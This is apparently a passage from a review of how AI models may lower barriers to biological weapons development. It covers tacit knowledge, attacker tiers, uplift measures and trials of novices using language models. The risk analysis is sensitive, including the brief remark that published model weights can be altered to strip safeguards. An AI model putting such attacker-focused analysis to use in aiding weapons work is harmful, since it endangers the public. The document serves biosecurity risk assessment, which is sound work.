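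The argument that models make errors will weaken as they improve, but the argument that laboratory work requires tacit skill does not depend on their accuracy. Laboratory trials could in principle separate the two barriers. In the largest trial so far, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' success. However, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong advice from the models accounted for some of the failures, so the result does not measure the tacit-skill barrier alone.

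AI assistance is also no longer limited to text. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, anticipated laboratory assistants that would produce images and video. He expected bodily skill to remain largely out of their reach. But he thought they could plausibly provide weak tacit knowledge, because it can be put into words, and communal knowledge, because a model can draw on many disciplines at once.

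Sandbrink and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree outright about communal knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it belongs to a team that has worked together on a specific project. No single member has all of it, and it tends to be lost when the team separates. On her view, a model trained on the published work of every discipline involved would still lack what that team learned. Sandbrink argues that the difficulty lies at least partly in combining different specialisms, which a model with broad knowledge may be able to do. Historical cases cannot settle this disagreement, because no past programme had such a model.

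### The sceptics' wider reply

Even if AI could put every useful tip into words, other barriers would remain. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. Like MITRE, they argued that an attacker with a plan still needs skills, materials and a laboratory. They knew of no empirical study that had connected information from a language model to these later steps. They therefore asked researchers to analyse the whole chain instead of testing biological knowledge alone, as does Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

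Their verdict on the models is now two years old, and much has changed since. Their criticism of the method has lasted better.

Researchers also disagree about how many people can already get past those barriers. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. The degree figures from Jia and colleagues suggest a far larger number, but they count people with a general biological education. The underlying disagreement is about how much skill a dangerous outcome requires, and the public evidence cannot resolve it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks is confidential.

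How strong a barrier practical skill is would affect how an assessor counts AI's contribution. If Jia and colleagues are right, the barrier was weak before chatbots existed, so little of the risk comes from AI removing it. But any help AI gives with information or planning then matters more, because a lack of practical skill is less likely to stop the people who receive it. If the sceptics are right, most people who receive that help would still fail at the practical work.

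### Language models and design tools

The dispute so far has concerned general-purpose language models. In a 2023 paper, Sandbrink argues that these models affect different barriers from biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents.

Language models make existing knowledge and abilities available to more people, so they mainly lower barriers for less skilled actors. Design tools mainly help actors who are already sophisticated, because turning a design into something physical takes skill, time and resources. These tools raise the upper limit on what such actors could achieve, which Sandbrink calls the ceiling of harm.

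A risk model should represent lower barriers and a higher ceiling separately. Lower barriers make a given attempt more likely to succeed and may also increase the number of attempts. A higher ceiling increases the harm a successful attempt could cause, even if the number of capable actors stays the same. A test of whether an AI model helps novices would not measure this second effect.

Uncertainty about the effects of biological weapons can deter even states that are able to build them. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops, and that Iraq probably held back in part because it was unsure its weapons would work. Design tools could weaken this barrier too if they made the weapons' effects more predictable.

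Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative, and design tools at the time could produce only proteins with fairly simple functions. Peppin and colleagues found that researchers had trouble using the tools' predictions outside simulations, even for legitimate drug development. The tools have advanced since, but as of September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from beginning to end and experiments confirmed the design.

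The boundary between the two classes is becoming less clear. Sandbrink expected language models to act as an interface to design tools, so that users could say what they wanted in ordinary language. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language-model agents, systems that carry out tasks with other software. The agents could choose biological tools and begin to operate them, and the researchers think this could lower the expertise users need. They tested only these first interactions, and recommend separate tests of whether agents can produce useful designs. If agents can, assessors could no longer assume that only experts can reach the higher ceiling.

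### When a machine does the handling

Laboratory automation could affect bodily skill, the part of tacit knowledge that seemed safest from AI. Bodily skill is hard to transfer because each person has to practise it. Once a robot performs the movement, this practical barrier becomes an informational one, because the skill is now a set of commands in a file that anyone can copy and an AI model may be able to write. Sandbrink described this possibility in 2023. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, treats AI-enabled tools as components of increasingly automated biological workflows.

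Researchers have shown that AI can direct some laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. In another project, AI agents controlling a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did by hand. These were legitimate experiments in laboratories that experts had set up, and the review still counts practical skill and physical execution as substantial barriers.

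Olvera explains why such results may not transfer easily to a novice. Specialists carefully calibrate companies' automated systems for one workflow and must recalibrate them for each new one. Participants in a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in 2014 compared this to aviation, where manufacturers build aircraft systematically from well-understood parts, but this doesn't enable a member of the public to build and fly one. Standard parts and machines reduce the need for some skills but also create a need for new ones.

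Automation also adds a barrier, because a person who relies on a robot needs access to one. The equipment's owner can refuse, and a commercial laboratory can check what its customers ask for. Olvera expects that no legitimate automated laboratory would do the most dangerous work, but says this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place. Automation could make the pathway safer or more dangerous, depending on whether institutional controls grow as fast as the need for manual skill shrinks.

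History gives some reason to doubt that the change will be quick. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that since the 1980s people have claimed that one biological technology after another would remove the need for expertise. Vogel cites long-running studies in which new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to become useful, although the studies concerned commercial products. Some of the predictions came from people with an interest in them. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) describes how leading synthetic biologists promoted "de-skilling" as a goal of their field, which alarmed the officials responsible for preventing misuse.

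The poor record of past predictions is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it is only weak evidence that the change will never come. Earlier technologies made particular procedures easier, but people still had to diagnose their own failures. AI models can now help with that too. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise transferable.

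### A barrier that holds today and one to rely on

Olvera argues that tacit knowledge is a real barrier today for someone who works without a mentor. Jia and colleagues argue that biosecurity professionals should not treat inexperience as a security strategy. Despite their apparent disagreement, both could be right about the same novice because they are partly answering different questions.

A barrier binds today if it stops most attempts by a given kind of actor with current tools. An assessor estimating next year's risk can count such a barrier, and would overstate the danger by leaving it out. To be relied on as protection, a barrier must also stop unusually able or persistent actors, and continue to do so as models and machines improve. Someone must also be able to notice if it weakens, which is difficult when the barrier is tacit knowledge. Olvera warns that if AI tools begin to acquire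 practical know-how, evaluations that test only textbook knowledge will not detect it.

Unlike the other barriers, institutional controls are ones that governments can inspect, fund and strengthen. Governments can also use them to make the other barriers harder to overcome. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the mere prospect of an inspection has led covert programmes to suspend work, move equipment and destroy documents, and that this disruption is especially damaging in biology. She therefore favours stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. But she opposes regulating new technologies on the basis of worst-case scenarios, and blames worst-case thinking for costly and ineffective biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

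Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build several layers of defence before AI's ability to help with biological weapons becomes undeniable. The case for starting early depends less on whether the tacit-knowledge barrier holds now than on how long it would take to build defences to replace it. If the barrier weakens, a developer can tighten access to a model kept on its own servers, but not to one whose weights it has published. A developer that publishes weights therefore needs the barrier to hold for as long as anyone might use the model.

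## Actors: skill, resources and intent

Whether a barrier stops an attempt depends on the actor. A trained biologist who asks a model why an experiment failed can test the suggested fix right away, while a beginner may have no laboratory to test it in. An explanation of the basics would help only the beginner, because the biologist already knows them.

Assessors sort potential attackers into classes, or actor tiers, by skill, resources and intent, and estimate the odds for each tier separately. Skill is what an actor knows and can do. Resources are money, equipment, premises, colleagues and time. Intent is whether the actor wants to cause mass harm, and how long they would keep trying.

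### Which of the three AI changes

AI most directly affects an actor's skill. It could also reduce the money an actor needs by doing work that the actor would otherwise pay a specialist to do. Righetti mentions that AI might lower the financial barrier but leaves this out of his calculation. AI might affect intent mainly by making an attack look achievable.

Most published schemes for classifying actors cover skill and resources but omit intent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates what models can do from who might misuse them and under what conditions, but it classes the actors by their capabilities and resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* grades an actor on skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, facilities, money and time, but not on motive. Omitting intent is reasonable when designing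 a test, because testers can recruit people with a given degree but not people who want to commit mass murder.

### How published schemes sort attackers

| Scheme | Classes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues | Novice with basic science training; semi-skilled person at master's level; expert team with doctorates and laboratory access; state programme | Matching scenarios to AI companies' safety thresholds |
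| Righetti | People with a PhD in laboratory biology; people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics; everyone else | Counting potential attackers |
| *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* | Lone actors; organised groups; insiders; states | Describing how AI's help differs between users |
| *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* | A profile of six attributes, each with four or five levels | Specifying whom a test represents |

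Anterola and colleagues adapted their four tiers from earlier biosecurity work. The first two tiers differ by an academic degree, but the third adds a higher degree, colleagues and a laboratory at once. Someone with a doctorate who works alone falls between tiers, as does a team of specialists without a laboratory. The scheme works best if skill and resources rise together. The researchers assume that they do when they match Google DeepMind's threshold, which describes actors by their resources, to other companies' thresholds for people with basic technical training.

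Righetti sorts people by education because governments publish good statistics on degrees and because most of the literature on biological weapons is about expertise. He acknowledges that he could have sorted them by wealth or personal initiative instead. A degree is a rough proxy for skill, since his middle group includes both a software engineer and a biology graduate who has worked in a laboratory for years. The groups also become harder to distinguish over time, so he stops his analysis of persistence at two years, because a graduate who spent longer learning laboratory biology could get a PhD instead.

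Righetti's limit of five people per group is also a matter of convenience. It excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out a nerve-agent attack in 1995, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. He also lists a wider range of actors, from untrained individuals to world-class teams with state backing. Their budgets overlap, so a group with $50 million could belong to either of two classes.

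The classes in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* overlap too. The review defines insiders by their position and the other classes by their size or backing, so an insider could also be a lone actor or work for a state. An assessor who added up the risk from all four classes could therefore count the same person twice. The overlap matters little in a discussion of how AI helps different people. According to the review, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting, while groups can turn information into action by pooling skills and facilities.

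A profile of six attributes can describe unusual combinations, but the boundaries between its levels are no firmer. The funding levels are based partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe. Nearly all of those plots cost less than $50,000, and they may be a poor guide to the cost of a CBRN attack. The levels also allow 12,500 profiles, so an assessor still has to choose a few. The taxonomy's worked example is inconsistent. It describes a radicalised researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which matches the lowest level of AI skill, but assigns the researcher the second level, which is for people who run models on their own systems.

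### People who fit no class well

Anterola and colleagues class a science graduate who has never worked in a laboratory as a novice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's older classification depends on what the person studied. Novices have only a general education, sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge of a relevant field but no practical experience of developing weapons, and experts have both. An engineer would therefore be a novice and need a model to explain the field, while someone with advanced training in theoretical biology would be closer to a sub-expert and need help with the practical work.

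People with intermediate skill may gain more from AI than beginners or experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself would mostly gain speed and breadth.

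The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, provides only a weak test of this idea. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign that prior experience of biology changed how much AI helped. But 84% of their 153 participants scored in roughly the lowest third of the experience scale, so the trial had few people with moderate experience to compare with the beginners.

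Small teams with mixed skills are harder to classify. A team might have one member with a doctorate, one who is good with computers and one with money. Averaging their skills would be a mistake, because a team needs only one member who can do each job. Treating them as an expert team would also be wrong if they cannot coordinate the work or keep it secret. Righetti's calculation counts people by their individual qualifications and does not explicitly model what a small group gains by working together. An assessor could instead ask, at each stage, whether any member can do the work and whether an AI model could replace a missing specialist.

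Insiders have skill and access to a laboratory but may have little money and no control over the premises. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes one such insider, a radicalised microbiologist who works alone and shares a university laboratory. It concludes that a model would add little to this person's knowledge and might help more with planning. A test for this kind of actor should therefore give planning tasks to people with real expertise, rather than a knowledge quiz to undergraduates.

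Skill with AI is separate from skill in biology, and neither Anterola and colleagues nor Righetti use it to define their classes. Someone who knows no biology may still be able to alter a published model to remove its safeguards. Scale AI, a company that took part in a trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks, concludes from the results that how effectively people work with a model is a significant factor in the risk.

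Hong and colleagues found less support for this in the laboratory. Neither previous experience with language models nor heavier use of them during the trial was clearly associated with better results. They could check this on only one task, because too few participants succeeded at the others. They had also given everyone four hours of training with language models beforehand, which may have reduced some of the differences between them. General ability did seem to matter, since among participants without AI, those who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed. A category of "novices" therefore includes people with quite different chances of success, and an attacker might be one of the more able.

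### Who counted as a novice

Hong and colleagues recruited participants with minimal laboratory experience, about four in five of them undergraduates. Half of the participants came from biological fields, a third from other sciences, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the trial in which Scale AI took part, recruited people from "diverse non-expert backgrounds" and gave them tasks that needed no laboratory.

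*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines "real uplift" as an AI system enabling a "naïve actor" to perform a complex technical task competently. Helping a specialist work twice as fast would not count, nor would helping a beginner get halfway to competence. Both could still matter to an attack, so a study that finds no real uplift in this sense has not ruled out other useful help.

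The two larger trials seem to conflict. In one, novices with AI could match or beat experts on computer-based tasks, but in the other, AI did not significantly improve novices' chances of completing laboratory work. The difference in tasks is the obvious explanation, but the trials also differed in their participants, the time allowed and the models used. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing the sizes of such effects.

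Trial results also do not transfer easily to a risk model. Righetti is a senior author on the laboratory trial, but its participants differ from the people in his model. In his hypothetical trial, people with science degrees work for three months. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and most of its participants had not yet graduated. To use its result in his model, an assessor would have to argue that the two groups would perform similarly.

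Persistence is another difference. The forecasts Righetti collected imply that, without AI, most of the graduates who succeeded would be people willing to try for a year or more. An eight-week trial of ordinary volunteers provides little evidence about such people. It may be more informative about the larger number who would give up within a few months, and Righetti thinks AI could not raise graduates' overall success rate by much without helping them.

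### Relative and absolute uplift

Relative uplift is the ratio between an actor's chance of success with AI and their chance without it. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two. They can rank the same actors in opposite orders, as these invented figures show:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who could succeed without AI | 20% | 0.1% |
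| Share who could succeed with AI | 25% | 0.3% |
| Relative uplift | 1.25 times | 3 times |
| Absolute uplift | 5 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Additional people who could succeed | 50 | 200 |

AI triples the novices' chances and raises the experts' by only a quarter, but each expert gains 25 times as many percentage points as each novice. Even so, the novices outnumber the experts by enough that AI adds four times as many capable novices as capable experts.

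The change in risk also depends on how many of these people would attempt an attack, and few would. If an expert were ten times as likely to try as a novice, the 50 additional experts would add two and a half times as many successful attacks as the 200 additional novices. The gap in deaths would be even wider if experts' attacks also killed more people.

Relative uplift is also limited by the starting chance of success. An expert who starts at 20% can improve at most fivefold, while a novice who starts at 0.1% could in principle improve a thousandfold. A novice's chance of success can therefore rise by a large ratio and still be tiny, while a small ratio for an expert can mean that the help removed most of the remaining obstacles. Reports of uplift need to give the starting level as well as the ratio.

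### Whether to watch novices or experts

The main reason to concentrate on novices is that they far outnumber specialists. Righetti estimates that there are roughly a hundred science graduates for every person with a PhD in laboratory biology. A technology that gave even a small share of those graduates a specialist's skills could greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. Righetti concentrates on small, unaffiliated actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

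Graduates outnumber PhDs by less once Righetti allows for success in the laboratory. He puts the ratio of capable graduates to capable PhDs at only about five to one, and he assumes that the PhDs are more likely to try. He concludes that experts account for much of the present risk, and that a large increase would come from technology powerful enough to make novices capable.

One reason to watch experts is that AI may help them before it helps novices. A model too unreliable to guide a beginner through a whole project may already solve the one problem holding up a specialist. If developers wait for trials to show that novices succeed, they may learn of the danger only after more skilled people have benefited for some time. Experts might also cause more harm. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can let expert users test and refine far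 more designs than before.

History offers limited support for this view. The suspect in the 2001 US anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher, and Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists. But Aum gave up on biological weapons after several failures, so training did not guarantee success. Skilled people may also make up a smaller share of attackers in future than in the past, because untrained people have more reason to try when AI can help them.

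Many current evaluations focus on novices. Anterola and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell how close models are to the companies' higher thresholds, which concern experts. Experts are harder to study because they are few, expensive to recruit and very different from one another. These difficulties justify smaller or differently designed studies, such as comparing each expert's work with and without AI, but they don't justify leaving experts out.

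People with partial training may deserve more attention than beginners or specialists, because they outnumber specialists and are better able than beginners to use a model's output. Anterola and colleagues include a tier for them but use it only to probe the upper edge of the novice threshold. If people with partial training gain the most from AI, tests of complete beginners would understate its effect, and tests of leading specialists could miss it.

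### How often anyone would try

Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that wanting to start an epidemic is exceptionally rare. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and simpler methods usually suit their aims better. A contagious disease could also kill the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, for instance, directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Some experts nevertheless thought attempts were plausible as "once-in-a-generation" events. Doomsday cults and a few other extremist movements might welcome indiscriminate killing, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect.

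Such rare intentions are hard to count. Plots that police stop early, or that the plotters abandon, may never enter a public database. For one toxin, public records suggest about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it. Interest also rises and falls. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so an average over past decades may not predict the next few years well.

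Intent may also depend on how feasible an attack looks. In Righetti's example, someone who expects a weapon to take a year and have a 1% chance of working seems less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance. He assumes that specialists are more likely to try, partly for this reason and partly because they are more aware that the option exists.

He counts people as having the goal of causing an epidemic only if they would put in at least about a month of effort in a given year. Someone who would like to cause one but considers it hopeless does not count. AI could therefore raise the measured rate of intent by making success seem more likely, even if no one's wishes changed. A model that held the rate fixed while raising the chance of success would understate AI's effect.

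It is unclear how much this would understate the effect. People who reject contagious weapons because of whom they might kill would still object if the work became easier. The number of attempts also depends on how attackers judge their odds of success, and they may be wrong. A model that gave confident but mistaken advice could encourage more attempts without a matching increase in successful attacks. Righetti suggests that future work could link the two rates formally. He expects intent to remain harder to estimate than the other quantities in his model, although government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range.

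## Uplift: what AI adds for a given person

Researchers cannot experiment on how many people would attempt an attack, but they can test how well people perform with and without AI. They usually compare a treatment group that can use a model with a control group that works under the same conditions without it. If researchers assign people at random, the two groups should be about equally talented and determined, so a large gap in their results probably comes from the model. In small groups, though, a few unusually able people can produce a gap by themselves.

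The control group sets the baseline for measuring uplift. Hong and colleagues gave their control group internet access but blocked all AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines now display. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. Such baselines are becoming less realistic because fewer people search the web without AI. A new model can also show large uplift over 2023 tools but none over last year's model.

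Besides absolute uplift (the difference) and relative uplift (the ratio), researchers often report an odds ratio. If $p_1$ is the share who succeed with AI and $p_0$ the share who succeed without it, the three measures are:

$$\text{difference} = p_1 - p_0 \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

In one task of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This result can be reported as a difference of 13.5 percentage points, a ratio of success rates of about 1.25 or an odds ratio of about 1.8. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but is further from 1 when success is common, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the ratio of success rates can badly overstate an effect.

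*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous requests, describes human trials as "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". Most of the published evidence therefore comes from tests of the model alone. Turner (2026) reviews the field in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focusing mainly on how far the results of these tests are from an estimate of real risk.

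### Tests of the model alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed marking scheme. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best known in this field, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many of them with images. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped to develop it. Test-takers have to pick out every correct statement from a list, so even specialists average only about 22%. One model outperformed 94% of experts on this test.

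A high score shows that a model can give expert advice to someone who asks an expert's question. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write such questions in technical language. A beginner may not know which details to mention, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong.

Many of the tests have also become too easy for current models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies and found that they relied most often on public benchmarks, all of which had saturated rapidly, including those meant to measure practical laboratory skill. Anthropic left several evaluations out of its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview because an earlier model had already saturated them.

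However, saturation is not complete. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a set of difficult ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, which in theory are relevant to real risks. A benchmark-wide average could hide these gains because scores on the many easy questions barely change.

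Some newer tests leave models plenty of room to improve. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent received the records up to a decision point and had to choose the next step. The two best agents met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This is evidence that the agents' laboratory judgement still lagged behind their knowledge in September 2026. But each agent tried each task only once, and the criteria rewarded agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, which may not always have been the only sensible one.

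OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three evaluations from the company's November 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. The model must predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments in one evaluation, invent new computational methods in another, and carry out simulated laboratory work in the third. Such tests become more relevant as AI agents take over whole tasks, but without a human user and a control group, they cannot measure uplift for any particular person.

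SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* gives another reason why measuring the model alone can be misleading. Scientists increasingly produce knowledge together with AI, with feedback in both directions. Measuring only the model could understate what a person can do with AI if they supply judgement that the model lacks, or overstate it if they fail to use what the model can provide.

### Plans on paper

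The simplest way to include a person is to have participants write a plan and ask experts to grade it. This shows whether AI helps people find and organise information. Nobody carries out the plan, so the grade depends on what the experts think would happen.

The first well-known studies of this kind date from early 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had small teams play attackers, and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. OpenAI's trial found small, non-significant gains in accuracy of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. Both studies tested models that are long out of date, so their findings are of little use for judging present risk. Their lasting contribution was to use a control group, which the 2023 exercise with MIT students had lacked.

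Anthropic has since repeated one such exercise with successive models. In the version described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology task. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

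| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview without a human | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. On average, the biologists did no better than the model working alone.

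These numbers are hard to compare because the groups are small and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three. Anterola and colleagues report results for some of the same models as ratios of protocol scores. The ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. With about ten people in a group, that increase could easily be due to chance. The apparent trend also ended with Opus 4.6, which was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues consider these the most relevant evaluations available for biological risk, but note that they follow no common standard and that outsiders cannot replicate them.

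A ratio of scores also differs from a ratio of success rates. Suppose plans written without AI earn 30 points on average and plans written with it earn 60, but every plan contains a fatal error. The score has doubled, while the share of plans that would work as written is zero in both groups. The improvement may still matter, because someone in a laboratory might notice and correct one or two errors but not six. A paper exercise can't measure how often people would make those corrections.

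Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, the equivalent of consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists said the model helped most where they knew least. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their field. The same doubt applies to any study that relies on users' impressions of how much AI helped them.

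### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* distinguishes uplift in knowledge from uplift in skill, and only a laboratory trial can test uplift in skill. The few public trials of this kind before 2026 were very small or short. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran a much larger one between June and August 2025.

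The study's 153 novices worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and faced five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

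The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people complete these tasks.

AI users did have the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). AI users also finished this task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because it leaves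 out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the experiment did not randomly assign attendance.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more AI users than controls completed the step.

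### Why the trial does not settle the question

It would be a mistake to read the main result as proof that AI does not help. The whole difference between the groups is one person. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a model that cuts success to a quarter as well as one that more than doubles it. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.)

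The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. Even if AI tripled the odds, a trial of this size would fail to detect the effect about a quarter of the time.

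The pooled estimate also does not prove that AI helps. Its interval includes 1, which would mean AI has no effect, and values below 1, which would mean it hinders people. The researchers designed the analysis after the trial had produced so few completions. That was a reasonable response, and other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but a method chosen after a disappointing result deserves less weight than one fixed beforehand. The results for the 22 steps are also not independent, because a person who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

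Mid-2025 models probably gave these novices a modest advantage, but probably did not make them several times as likely to succeed at a typical task. This is still useful evidence against both very large effects and complete reassurance. It applies only to novices like these, working for this length of time with these models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

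The participants' conditions were also easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. If AI mainly helps people get through the early steps, as the step-by-step results suggest, some of its benefit might appear only after several more months of work.

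The charity Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The Forum announced in advance, in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, that a review by biosafety and national security experts would determine whether and when to publish the results. Such a review is sensible, but it could bias the public record towards reassuring results, since a trial in which novices succeeded with AI would be more sensitive than one in which they failed.

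### When the advice was wrong

Some readers thought the trial confirmed that practical skill is what holds novices back, and others thought the models had not been good enough. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one of the core tasks, in which participants first had to choose a workable plan, which needed no laboratory skill, and then carry it out by hand.

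In the AI group, 60 people got far enough to request materials, and 12 of them completed the task. Only 29 of the 60 had a workable plan by their last attempt, so the 12 are about 41% of those who could have succeeded. The original coding counted 56 as having chosen correctly, which made the work by hand look like a bigger obstacle than it was. The notebooks show that many participants had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones.

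This means that about half of the 60 would have failed however good their manual skills were, and the transcripts show that the models often gave them wrong advice. The 41% probably overestimates what everyone would have achieved with a good plan, because people who reached a workable plan despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the practical step anyway.

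The counts also cover only the AI group, so they help explain why people failed despite having AI, but they do not measure how much correct advice would have helped beyond the internet alone. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models handled poorly worded questions much worse. They expect that trials of newer models could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but it is based on tests of the models' advice, not on trials with people who followed it.

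### Fourfold accuracy at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, was published in the same month as the laboratory trial and found a much larger effect. It gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest of them. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but it labels the interval as one for an odds ratio. Its adjusted accuracy figures, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, imply that novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate. That is still a large effect, although these novices got most answers wrong.

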